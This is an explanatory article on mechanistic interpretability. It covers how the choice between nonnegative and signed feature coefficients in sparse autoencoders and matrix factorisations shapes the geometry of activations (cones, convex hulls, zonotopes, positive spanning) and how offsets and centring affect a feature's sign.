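# Nonnegative and signed feature coefficients in neural activations, and the geometry each implies

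## What does it mean for a feature's coefficient to be nonnegative or signed?

Much research on the inner workings of neural networks starts from their activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). A single entry of that vector seldom means much on its own. Researchers therefore try to rewrite the whole vector as a sum of a few meaningful parts. Each part pairs a fixed direction, the same for every input, with a number for how much of that direction the present input has. Methods differ on whether that number, the coefficient, may fall below zero, and the difference affects what they can find. In symbols, the sum is

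x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, each d is a feature direction, each a is its coefficient, and b is an offset, a constant vector added to every activation. The m directions form the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary, so the formula shortens to x = b + Da. Only the coefficients change from one input to the next. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) use this model in *AbsTopK* and note that b can also be treated as one more direction whose coefficient is always 1.

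As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the model is linear only in the step from coefficients to activation, and the network may compute the coefficients from a text or an image in any way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a simple check of that step in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added a vision model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its vector for a picture with both. Ten further examples gave similar results, while the same sum on raw pixels did no better than a baseline. However, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists a number of nonlinear counterexamples and treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

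The number of features m can exceed the number of entries in x. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Sparsity limits interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition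 remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### A detector or an axis

The formula doesn't determine the sign of a coefficient. One view treats a feature as a detector. Klindt and colleagues imagine a variable that equals 1 when an elephant is in the scene and 0 when there is none. A half-hidden elephant might have a value in between. Such a feature is one-sided, meaning its coefficient is zero or positive, because 0 already represents the complete absence of an elephant.

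In the other picture, a feature is an axis with two ends. Zhu and colleagues use the example of gender. In a sentence about a monarch, a coefficient of one sign makes "king" the fitting word, and the opposite sign makes it "queen". Zero is then a midpoint rather than an absence. Such a feature is signed, and also bipolar because its two signs have opposite meanings.

Elhage and colleagues mention both signed features (a gender direction in word vectors) and nonnegative ones (curve detectors in vision models), but their toy data contain only nonnegative features. Each coefficient is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The pairs and the pentagon are therefore results about nonnegative features, and the pairs depend on that restriction. Two unrelated features can point in opposite directions along one line because the network's output step replaces negative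 readings with zero. When only one feature is active, the other's reading is negative and so becomes zero. When both are active they cancel, but sparsity makes this rare. If coefficients could be negative, −1 for one feature would produce the same activation as +1 for the other, and no decoder could tell them apart.

### Where a sparse autoencoder fixes the sign

When Barez and colleagues state the linear hypothesis, they let the coefficients be any real numbers. The standard tool for finding features in practice is narrower. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units, or latents. In its simplest form it has two steps:

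a = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Da + b

The encoder W takes one weighted sum of the activation's entries for each latent, and c shifts the result. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of D by that latent's coefficient, adds the results, and adds the decoder bias b, which serves as the offset. Training moves the rebuilt vector x̂ towards x, while a penalty on the size of the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. The hidden layer is usually much wider than the activation. For example, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Some versions omit the decoder bias, in effect setting b to zero, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*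 (2023) does in its equations.

Only the ReLU restricts signs in this design. The entries of D can be positive or negative, so a latent with a positive coefficient can lower some entries of the activation, but it cannot contribute a negative multiple of its direction.

Nonnegativity is a separate choice from sparsity. Zhu and colleagues show this by deriving the encoder from the older problem of sparse coding. They start with all coefficients at zero and take one step of a standard algorithm for that problem. This leaves a separate problem for each coefficient a: minimise ½(a − u)² + λ|a|, where u measures how far x − b extends along the feature's direction and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If a may take either sign, the answer is u − λ when u is above λ, u + λ when u is below −λ, and zero in between. If a must be nonnegative, the answer is max(u − λ, 0), which is a ReLU with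 a bias of −λ. Both answers are sparse, but the ReLU sets the coefficient to zero for every negative u, however large.

The same holds for the popular TopK variant, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and zeroes the rest. If at least k outputs are nonnegative, TopK keeps no negative ones, even without a ReLU. Zhu and colleagues propose ranking the outputs by absolute value instead, which would keep large outputs of either sign.

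### Entries, directions and coefficients

The sign of a feature's coefficient is easy to confuse with the signs of the entries in its direction or in the activation. Suppose b = 0. If d = (0.6, −0.8) and a = 2, the activation is (1.2, −1.6), so the direction and the activation each have a negative entry even though the coefficient is positive. If d = (−0.6, −0.8) and a = −2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), which has no negative entries even though the coefficient is negative. So you can't tell whether a layer's features are one-sided by checking whether its activations ever go below zero.

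Three older matrix factorisation methods differ in which of the data, features and coefficients they require to be nonnegative. Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Lee and Seung (1999) popularised in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, requires all three to be nonnegative so that parts add up to a whole without cancelling, as a nose and two eyes add up to a face. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) rules out NMF because it accepts only nonnegative data, and the representations the paper studies have entries of both signs.

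One workaround is to split the data first. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* describes running NMF on image patches separated into positive-contrast and negative-contrast channels. The method did not find the oriented edge filters that most image processing relies on. This split acts on the entries of the data and does not determine whether a feature has one side or two.

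Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), from *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2010), requires only the coefficients to be nonnegative, so directions can have negative entries. The multimodal framework uses it with an added sparsity penalty. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the hidden neurons of language models, on the grounds that nonnegativity gives additive, parts-based features. Only part of Lee and Seung's argument carries over, because two features with positive coefficients can still cancel each other in an entry of the activation where their directions have opposite signs.

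Classical sparse coding allows coefficients to be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search for a dictionary and coefficients that reconstruct the data, with a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size. In this formulation, a negative coefficient means the opposite direction.

| Method | Entries of the activation | Entries of a direction | Coefficients | Offset |
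|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative | none |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | either sign | nonnegative | none |
| Classical sparse coding | either sign | either sign | either sign | often the data mean, subtracted beforehand |
| ReLU SAE | either sign | either sign | nonnegative | learned, as decoder bias |

A ReLU SAE has the same sign pattern as semi-NMF, although it developed from sparse coding. The constraint on the coefficients also determines the shape of the set of possible activations, which is a cone when the coefficients must be nonnegative.

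The sign constraint also determines whether d and −d represent the same feature. In a signed model, replacing the direction d with −d and its coefficient a with −a changes nothing, so the choice of which end is positive is a convention. A nonnegative model doesn't allow this swap, so d and −d are two different features.

Some early evidence on how much nonnegativity helps people interpret features comes from word vectors. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse, nonnegative code with singular value decomposition, a standard method whose coefficients are dense and signed. In a test of how interpretable people found the dimensions, precision rose from 46% with singular value decomposition to 92% with the sparse, nonnegative code. Because the two methods differed in both sparsity and sign, the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

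### Sign splitting

A nonnegative code can still represent an axis. Any number is the difference of two nonnegative ones:

a = a⁺ − a⁻, with a⁺ = max(a, 0) and a⁻ = max(−a, 0)

so a·d = a⁺·d + a⁻·(−d). A coefficient of −3 on d becomes a coefficient of 3 on −d. This is sign splitting, the replacement of one signed feature by two one-sided features with opposite directions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) applies it to a whole dictionary at once: whatever D can express with signed coefficients, the doubled dictionary [D, −D] can express with nonnegative ones.

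So a nonnegative dictionary can represent any activation that a signed one can, provided it has enough latents. Splitting a signed coefficient a into a⁺ and a⁻ keeps the code just as sparse, because at most one of them is above zero, and leaves the penalty unchanged, because they sum to |a|. But it uses two latents for one axis. According to Wieciech and colleagues, if a fraction p of the features in a nonnegative dictionary of width H come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary can do the same job with H(1 − p/2) latents. For example, if a fifth of 10,000 latents are in pairs, a signed dictionary needs 9,000, and the width would halve only if every latent had a partner.

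Trained networks do produce such pairs. *Energy-Based Spherical Sparse Coding* (2017) cites a finding by Shang and colleagues that image networks with ReLUs tend to learn filters in pairs, each the negative of the other, and that keeping both signs of the response let them halve the number of filters. In SAEs, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of latents with opposite encoder weights and opposite decoder directions. Their score multiplies the two cosine similarities, so a perfect antipodal pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but they checked for these and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Rarer latents scored lower, so this result isn't evidence that most of a dictionary consists of split axes.

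Sparsity plays a similar role in a theory of biological neurons, which cannot fire at negative rates. According to *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026), a variable that is rarely at rest requires the least firing when two channels encode it, an ON channel for high values and an OFF channel for low ones. As the variable gets sparser, the OFF channel covers less of the range, and past a threshold it disappears. The parallel with SAEs is suggestive, though the theory minimises firing rates and an SAE has a different objective.

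A pair of nonnegative features for opposite concepts is also less constrained than a signed axis. When one signed feature is split into two nonnegative latents, they point in exactly opposite directions and are never active together. Separate nonnegative features for "male" and "female" could have directions at some other angle, or both be active in a sentence about a married couple. Signed coefficients have the opposite problem, since a signed dictionary can assign −1 to the elephant direction even if that corresponds to nothing the network represents.

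### Naming, counting and steering

Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the inputs on which its coefficient is highest and asking what they have in common. This is enough for a nonnegative feature, but for a signed feature it leaves out the inputs at the negative end, which may need a name of their own, not necessarily the opposite of the first. *Energy-Based Spherical Sparse Coding* makes this point about images, where a pattern and its negative can show quite different things. Wieciech and colleagues had the two sides of their signed latents judged blind and found that clear opposites were rare.

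The same problem affects counting, because a list of latents includes a split axis twice, as two entries with no link between them. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues therefore tested only one latent from each antipodal pair to avoid measuring the same line twice.

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature direction to an activation to change what the network does. If the feature is an axis, subtracting the direction should push the network towards the other end, from "king" towards "queen". If it is an elephant detector, subtraction should have a sensible effect only until the coefficient reaches zero, because a negative amount of elephant has no meaning. Wieciech and colleagues report that one signed latent steered the network in both directions, whereas a pair of supposedly opposite nonnegative latents did not. Together with their finding on names, this means that a direction can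 have an effect both ways even if no one can name its two ends as opposites.

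## What shape do activations fill under each assumption?

The allowed coefficient values also determine which activations a dictionary can produce. If the offset b is zero, then x = Da. A nonzero offset moves the set of possible activations without changing its shape. Multiplying by D is linear, so this set is a stretched, sheared or flattened copy of the set of allowed coefficients. If the allowed coefficients fill a bounded shape with flat sides, the copy has flat sides too, and each of its corners comes from a corner of the original. In that case, it is enough to apply D to the corners of the coefficient set.

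The simplest case has two directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). The activation is then (a₁, a₂), so the set of possible activations is the same as the set of allowed coefficient pairs.

### Six constraints and their shapes

If the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, every activation is a weighted average of the directions, so the activations fill the directions' convex hull. When one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, the activation is the corresponding direction itself. For d₁ and d₂, the hull is the line segment between them. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from remote sensing. One pixel may cover several materials on the ground, and the model treats the pixel's spectrum as an average of the pure materials' spectra, weighted by how much of each material is present.

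The hull is a simplex if the directions are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. Each activation then has exactly one set of weights. An n-dimensional space can contain at most n + 1 affinely independent directions, so the hull of a dictionary with many more directions than that is not a simplex.

If the coefficients may also sum to less than one, the coefficient set gains a corner at zero. The activations then fill the convex hull of the directions and the origin, which here is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With no limit on the sum, the activations fill a cone, which contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The cone of d₁ and d₂ is the upper-right quadrant.

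If features act like detectors with a maximum reading, each coefficient plausibly has its own limit, as in the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, where each ranges from 0 to 1. The set of possible coefficients is then a cube with 2ᵐ corners, one for each way of switching m features fully on or off. The corresponding set of activations is a zonotope, which contains every sum you can make by taking one point from each segment between the origin and a feature direction. For d₁ and d₂, it is a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

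Signed coefficients can be limited by requiring their absolute values to sum to at most one. Each corner of the resulting shape has a single nonzero coefficient, either 1 or −1, so the activations fill the convex hull of the directions and their negatives. This is a symmetric polytope, and for d₁ and d₂ it is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). If signed coefficients have no limit, the activations fill the linear span of the directions, which here is the whole plane.

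### What a third direction changes

Now add d₃ = (−1, −1). The dictionary has more directions than dimensions, as in superposition, and several of the shapes change.

| Constraint on the coefficients | Set of activations | With d₁, d₂ | With d₁, d₂, d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonnegative, sum equal to one | convex hull | segment | triangle around the origin |
| nonnegative, sum at most one | convex hull with the origin added | triangle | the same triangle around the origin |
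| nonnegative | cone | quadrant | whole plane |
| each between 0 and 1 | zonotope | square | hexagon |
| signed, absolute values sum to at most one | symmetric polytope | diamond | the same hexagon |
| signed | linear span | whole plane | whole plane |

The three directions sum to zero, so the origin is their average and already lies inside their triangle. Adding it as an extra corner has no effect. The cone changes most, because it now covers the whole plane. Each pair of directions generates one sector, and the three sectors have angles of 90°, 135° and 135°. Nonnegative coefficients can therefore reach every activation that signed coefficients can.

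The two hexagons coincide for a related reason. The cube of coefficients between 0 and 1 has eight corners. Setting all three coefficients to 0 or all three to 1 gives the origin, and the other six corners give the three directions and their three pairwise sums. Each pairwise sum is the negative of the remaining direction, so these six points are also the corners of the symmetric polytope. In this example, a one-sided model and a signed model therefore allow exactly the same activations. The set of possible activations can't show which model is right, although how often each activation occurs might.

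The models still differ in how many features they need to represent a point. Representing (−1, 0) takes one feature if coefficients can be negative (−d₁) and two if they can't (d₂ + d₃).

### When nonnegativity excludes nothing

Directions positively span a space if their nonnegative combinations fill it. Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry and classification of positive frames*, give two equivalent tests for directions that already span the space with signed coefficients. One is that the origin lies strictly inside their convex hull. The other is that some weights λ, all above zero, make the directions cancel:

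λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₘdₘ = 0

This second test gives a way to remove negative coefficients from any signed code for an activation. Adding tλᵢ to each coefficient leaves the activation unchanged because the added terms cancel, and once t is large enough, no coefficient is negative. In the example, every λ is 1, and adding 1 to each entry of (−1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 1), the code for d₂ + d₃.

Once the directions positively span the space, nonnegativity alone excludes no activation. It also doesn't determine a unique set of coefficients, because the coefficients can grow together without changing the activation. The assumption restricts the activations only when combined with a further condition, such as sparsity or a limit on the size of the coefficients.

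A nonnegative code can also need many more active features than a signed code to reach the same point. Mondal and colleagues give a standard example with n + 1 directions in n dimensions, made up of the n coordinate directions and the negative of their sum. A signed code reaches the opposite of the first coordinate direction with one active feature, but a nonnegative code needs n, because it has to add the negative sum to the other n − 1 coordinate directions.

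Sign splitting avoids this drawback by giving every coordinate direction its own opposite, but it needs 2n directions. A classical theorem by Davis shows that these two examples are the extremes in size. If a set positively spans n dimensions and would stop doing so if any one member were removed, it has between n + 1 and 2n members. According to *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026), such a set has 2n members only if it consists of two opposite directions on each of n independent lines.

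A linear encoder that assigns coefficients a to an activation x must assign −a to −x, so it cannot give both nonnegative coefficients unless all the coefficients are zero. If a layer's activations include opposite vectors, the encoder needs a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, to give them nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero.

Directions fail to positively span a space if some half-space with its boundary through the origin contains them all. If they all lie strictly inside that half-space, their cone is pointed, meaning it contains no complete line. A pointed cone therefore never contains both x and −x unless x is zero. The quadrant is pointed. The cone of d₁, −d₁ and d₂ is the upper half of the plane, which excludes half of all activations but is not pointed because it contains the whole horizontal axis. The cone in NMF is always pointed because its directions have no negative entries,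 but the cones in semi-NMF and SAEs need not be.

### Random directions and trained ones

How likely are directions to positively span a space if nobody arranges them to? Wendel's theorem gives the answer for random directions. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state it under two conditions. Reversing any of the directions must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any n of them must be linearly independent with probability 1. The probability that m directions in n dimensions all lie in one half-space is then

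P = [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)] / 2ᵐ⁻¹

where C(m−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m − 1. For five directions in the plane, P = (1 + 4)/16 = 5/16, so they positively span the plane with probability 11/16.

Counting confirms the result for the plane. Suppose five directions lie along five fixed lines through the origin, and each can point either way along its line. This gives 32 equally likely arrangements. A direction is on the same side as a vector w when the angle between them is less than 90°. As w rotates through a full circle, it crosses two boundaries for each line, so it passes through ten sectors. Each sector corresponds to one arrangement in which all five directions are on the same side as w. The probability that all five fit on one side is therefore 10/32, or 5/16.

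Surrounding the origin takes more directions in higher dimensions. *Positive hulls of random walks and bridges* (2021) gives a probability of 7/8 that the tetrahedron formed by four random points in three dimensions does not contain the origin.

Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, rewrite P as the probability of at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 fair coin tosses. With m = 2n directions there are 2n − 1 tosses, so P is exactly 1/2 by symmetry. When n is large, P drops sharply around this point. In 4,096 dimensions, the probability that random directions lie in a common half-space is about 98% for 8,000 directions and about 1% for 8,400.

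SAEs are usually far beyond that point. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 or more latents on 4,096-entry activations from Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B. For 32,768 random directions in that space, the probability that all lie in a common half-space is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, by a bound that Hug and Schneider use. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that Wendel's formula also holds, up to an exponentially small correction, for vectors whose entries are independent draws from a suitable symmetric distribution, including discrete ones.

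Wendel's theorem assumes random directions, with d and −d equally likely, but training a dictionary with nonnegative coefficients fixes the sign of each direction. If all activations share a large common component, the directions may point partly along it, and even a very wide dictionary could then have a pointed cone. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes a design that can produce such a cone. Each direction is a weighted average of data points, so every reconstruction stays inside the cone of the data. If the data lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, so do the directions, however many there are.

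The antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues found are evidence against a pointed cone. One exactly opposite pair puts a complete line in the cone, which is then no longer pointed, although it need not fill the space. The cone is pointed exactly when some vector w has a positive inner product with every column of D. For a particular dictionary, a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can check this directly, without relying on probabilities.

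### What sparsity and size limits restore

A typical SAE uses only a few latents for each input, so its reconstructions do not fill the whole cone of its dictionary. If at most k coefficients can be nonzero and all must be nonnegative, each choice of k directions gives a small cone, and the possible activations form the union of these cones. Allowing signed coefficients replaces each cone with a subspace of up to k dimensions, so the possible activations form a union of subspaces.

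The constraints that Zhu and colleagues derive for different SAEs fit this division. TopK gives the union of cones, and their absolute-value version of TopK gives the union of subspaces. JumpReLU, another common variant, sets every encoder output below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It has no fixed k, but each coefficient must be either zero or at least as large as the threshold. All these sets are only outer limits, because the encoder may never produce some of the codes that the constraint allows.

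"Sparse coding" can refer to either union, because *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) includes nonnegativity in its definition and the classical definition does not.

With the three directions in the plane, allowing only one active feature gives three rays in the nonnegative model and three full lines in the signed model. If two features may be active, both models reach the whole plane. In the signed model, each pair of features spans the plane, so most points have three codes. For example, (2, 1) can be written as 2d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₃ or −d₂ − 2d₃, and only the first has nonnegative coefficients. The three nonnegative sectors meet only at their edges, so combining nonnegativity with the two-feature limit gives every point a unique code.

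That result requires sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours in a plane. It assigns red, green and blue to three directions 120° apart, with coefficients between 0 and 1. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. Allowing at most two active colours makes the code unique, so this point can only represent dark red. But the model then cannot represent salmon or white, which both contain all three colours.

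In a space with thousands of dimensions, sparsity excludes far more than the sign constraint does. A 64-dimensional cone or subspace has no volume in a 4,096-dimensional space, and neither does any finite union of them. But within each choice of active directions, the sign constraint is still severe. If the k directions are linearly independent, their subspace consists of 2ᵏ cones, one for each pattern of signs, and the nonnegative model allows only one. For k = 64, the smallest value Bhalla and colleagues used in their TopK SAEs, that is one cone out of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The restriction matters less if the dictionary also contains directions close to the opposites of those 64, because another choice of latents can then cover some of the missing cones.

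A dictionary can therefore positively span the whole space even though each small cone is pointed. *Simplicial and Conical Decomposition of Positively Spanning Sets* (2020) proves the related result that any positively spanning set in n dimensions splits into at most 2ⁿ groups that each generate a pointed cone.

A ReLU SAE trains with a penalty on the sum of its coefficients, which penalizes some activations more than their opposites, even if the model can produce both. With nonnegative coefficients on d₁, d₂ and d₃, the point (1, 0) needs a sum of at least 1, but (−1, 0) needs at least 2. With signed coefficients, the smallest sum of absolute values is 1 for both. The shapes in the table show the same difference, since the triangle extends 1 to the right of the origin but only 1/2 to the left, while the hexagon extends 1 both ways. In the example with n + 1 directions, the ratio between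 the two nonnegative sums is n to 1.

### From a cone to a simplex and back

A pointed cone and a convex hull differ mainly in whether the overall size of an activation matters. If a cone is pointed, some vector w has a positive inner product with every direction. Divide each nonzero activation x by its inner product with w:

x / (w·x) = Σ αᵢ · dᵢ / (w·dᵢ), with αᵢ = aᵢ(w·dᵢ) / (w·x)

The new weights αᵢ are nonnegative, and they sum to one because the terms aᵢ(w·dᵢ) add up to w·x. Every rescaled activation therefore lies in the convex hull of the rescaled directions dᵢ / (w·dᵢ). This hull is the slice of the cone where w·x = 1, and it is a simplex if the original directions are linearly independent.

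For the quadrant, w can be (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) then becomes (0.75, 0.25), a point on the segment between d₁ and d₂. The activation (6, 2) becomes the same point, because rescaling keeps only proportions. A different w tilts the slice and moves its corners, but each corner stays on the same edge of the cone. A method that looks for the corners of a simplex can therefore also look for the edges of a pointed cone. Dividing by a small w·x magnifies any noise in the activation, so these activations need care. Dividing by the ordinary length of x instead would produce a patch of a sphere, with its corners in the same directions.

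This rescaling fails for d₁, d₂ and d₃. If a vector w has positive inner products with d₁ and d₂, its inner product with d₃ must be negative, because the three directions sum to zero. More generally, no slice exists when the directions positively span the space.

The reverse step, from a convex hull to a cone, is always possible. If the activations lie in a convex hull, their coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one. When we append a constant coordinate of 1 to every direction and every activation, the last row of x = Da is 1 = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ, so the equation now includes the condition on the sum. The extended activations therefore lie in the cone of the extended directions, which is always pointed because every extended direction has a positive last coordinate.

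Appending a 1 to each activation turns the triangle around the origin into a cone with edges along (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). These three vectors are linearly independent even though the original directions were not, so each activation has only one code. The origin, for example, becomes (0, 0, 1), whose coefficients are all 1/3. This step is valid only if the coefficients sum to one. Applying it to activations from an ordinary cone would impose that sum on coefficients that need not have it.

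Requiring the coefficients to sum to one also affects how concepts combine. Bhalla and colleagues compare SAEs that treat concepts as directions and reconstruct activations in a sparse cone with models that treat concepts as points and reconstruct activations in a sparse convex hull. In the hull, raising one coefficient means lowering others. If two concepts vary independently and always occur together, each corner of the hull represents some combination of the two, and no subset of corners isolates either concept. In the cone, the coefficients need not sum to one, so removing one concept's terms can leave the other's contribution intact.

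## How does a mean offset change the shape, and when is a feature's sign well defined?

The examples in the previous section set the offset b to zero because a nonzero b moves the set of activations without changing its shape. The offset does affect the signs of the coefficients, though, because b is the activation at which every coefficient is zero.

To see this, choose any constant vector c with one entry per feature. Then

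b + Da = (b − Dc) + D(a + c)

The coefficients a with offset b give the same activation as the coefficients a + c with offset b − Dc, for every input. In a finite data set each coefficient has a smallest value, so some choice of c makes all the coefficients nonnegative. If a method can choose the offset freely, a good fit with nonnegative coefficients is therefore not evidence that the features are one-sided.

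### Three examples

Suppose a feature with offset b and direction d has two states, with coefficients −1 and +1, so the activations are b − d and b + d. Moving the offset to b − d changes the coefficients to 0 and 2 and makes the feature one-sided without changing the activations. Moving the offset to b + d and reversing the direction also gives coefficients of 0 and 2, but with the other state at zero. If grammatical number is such a feature, its activations fit an axis from singular to plural, a detector for plurals and a detector for singulars equally well.

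Even a feature with the three states −1, 0 and +1 can be given the coefficients 0, 1 and 2 by moving the offset from b to b − d, so the argument for the signed description has to rest on how often each state occurs. If 90% of inputs are in the middle state and 5% are at each end, the signed coefficient is nonzero on 10% of inputs and the shifted one on 95%. If we require the most common state to have coefficient zero, we get the signed description. If 90% of inputs were at the lower end instead, the same requirement would give 0, 1 and 2, and the feature would be one-sided.

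A nonnegative dictionary can use sign splitting instead of the shifted code. When 90% of inputs are in the middle state, the two split coefficients sum to 0.1 on average, while the single shifted coefficient averages 1. A sparsity penalty on an SAE therefore favors learning an antipodal pair over moving the offset.

The third example is a one-sided feature that is active on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1. Its average coefficient is 0.01, so subtracting the mean makes the coefficient −0.01 on 99% of inputs and +0.99 on the remaining 1%. The coefficient is now usually negative and never zero, although the network hasn't changed and the negative values don't represent an opposite property. Moving the offset doesn't change the gap between the two values, their frequencies or the long tail on the positive side. These properties are better evidence about a feature than the sign of its centred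 coefficient.

### What fixes the offset

If the feature directions are linearly independent and the coefficients must be nonnegative, requiring every coefficient to reach zero on some input fixes the offset for a given choice of directions. Adding a constant to a coefficient whose minimum is zero would either make it negative or stop it from reaching zero. But the directions can still be reversed. If a coefficient a has a maximum M, replacing its direction d with −d and a with M − a gives another valid description. With m such features there are 2ᵐ descriptions, each with its offset at a different corner of the box of possible coefficients. A coefficient with no upper limit can't be reversed this way, so it has only one possible zero.

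Requiring a signed coefficient to reach zero doesn't determine which value should be zero. The three-state feature, for example, reaches zero whether it is written as {−1, 0, +1}, {0, 1, 2} or {−2, −1, 0}, so a sparsity rule is needed to choose among them. Counting nonzero coefficients places zero at the most frequent value, while penalising absolute size places it at the median, which minimises the average absolute distance. The two rules agree for any feature that is at one resting value more than half the time, including the feature that is active on 1% of inputs. When two states are equally common, neither rule determines which should be zero, so the feature's sign is a convention that more data can't settle.

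When a dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than dimensions, some changes to the coefficients alter neither the activation nor the offset, as with the three directions that sum to zero in the previous section. Unlike c, these changes can differ between inputs, so fixing the offset does not always determine whether a coefficient is negative.

The dictionary can also replace the offset entirely. If the directions span the space, some c satisfies Dc = b, and the model with coefficients a + c and no offset produces the same activations. The latents with nonzero entries in c are then active on almost every input. A sparse code rules this out only if it limits the number of active latents, or penalizes their size, strictly enough.

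### Centring a cone and centring a convex hull

Centring, or subtracting the data mean, affects a cone and a convex hull differently. If the activations fill a pointed cone with its apex at the origin, and the coefficient vectors average to ā, then the mean activation is μ = Dā and centring moves the apex to −μ. For example, if the cone is the upper-right quadrant and the mean is (1, 1), the apex moves to (−1, −1).

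The centred data no longer lie in any pointed cone with its apex at the origin. If they did, some vector w would have a positive inner product with every nonzero centred activation, but these inner products average to zero. The edges of the original cone are also no longer rays from the origin. For example, (3, 0) and (6, 0) lie on the same edge of the quadrant, but after centring they become (2, −1) and (5, −1), which point in different directions. A method that measures angles from the origin would treat them as different mixtures of features.

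In a convex hull the coefficients sum to one, so the subtraction can be shared out among the corners:

x − μ = Σ aᵢdᵢ − (Σ aᵢ)μ = Σ aᵢ(dᵢ − μ)

Subtracting the mean μ shifts every corner along with the data and leaves each activation's coefficients unchanged. A method that searches for corners therefore finds the same ones, shifted by −μ. The direction from the origin to a corner changes, so a researcher who wants to use it as a feature direction still has to decide which point to measure it from.

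Centring the data moves a cone's apex to −μ. A method that fits an offset can account for this shift, so centring causes problems only if the method assumes that the offset is zero.

### From orthogonal vectors to a regular simplex

Centring can also make unrelated one-sided features look like opposites. Take k features at right angles, exactly one of which is active on each input, always at strength 1. The activations are the one-hot vectors e₁, …, eₖ, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If all k are equally common, their mean has every entry equal to 1/k. The centred vectors then satisfy

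(eᵢ − μ)·(eⱼ − μ) = 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k for i ≠ j

and each has squared length 1 − 1/k. Dividing gives a cosine of −1/(k − 1) between any two of them. The distances between the points haven't changed, so they are still the corners of a regular simplex, but the simplex is now centred on the origin.

For k = 3, centring widens the angle between the vectors from 90° to 120°. For k = 1,000, the vectors stay nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.001. For k = 2, the cosine is −1, so two mutually exclusive features at right angles become exact opposites and look like one bipolar axis, even if the network has two separate detectors. This also happens when the two features are not equally common. If one is active on 1% of inputs and the other on the rest, the centred vectors are 0.99(e₁ − e₂) and −0.01(e₁ − e₂). The coefficients 0.99 and −0.01 are the same as those of the rare feature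 in the third example.

The same simplex appears in image classifiers and similar networks through an effect called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered it in 2020, according to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026). When training continues until the loss approaches zero, the last-layer activations of all training examples in a class converge to one point. If the classes are equally represented and the layer has at least k − 1 dimensions for k classes, the k points form a regular simplex. The output weights for each class become proportional to that class's point minus the average of all k points, so the weights form a simplex centred on the origin.

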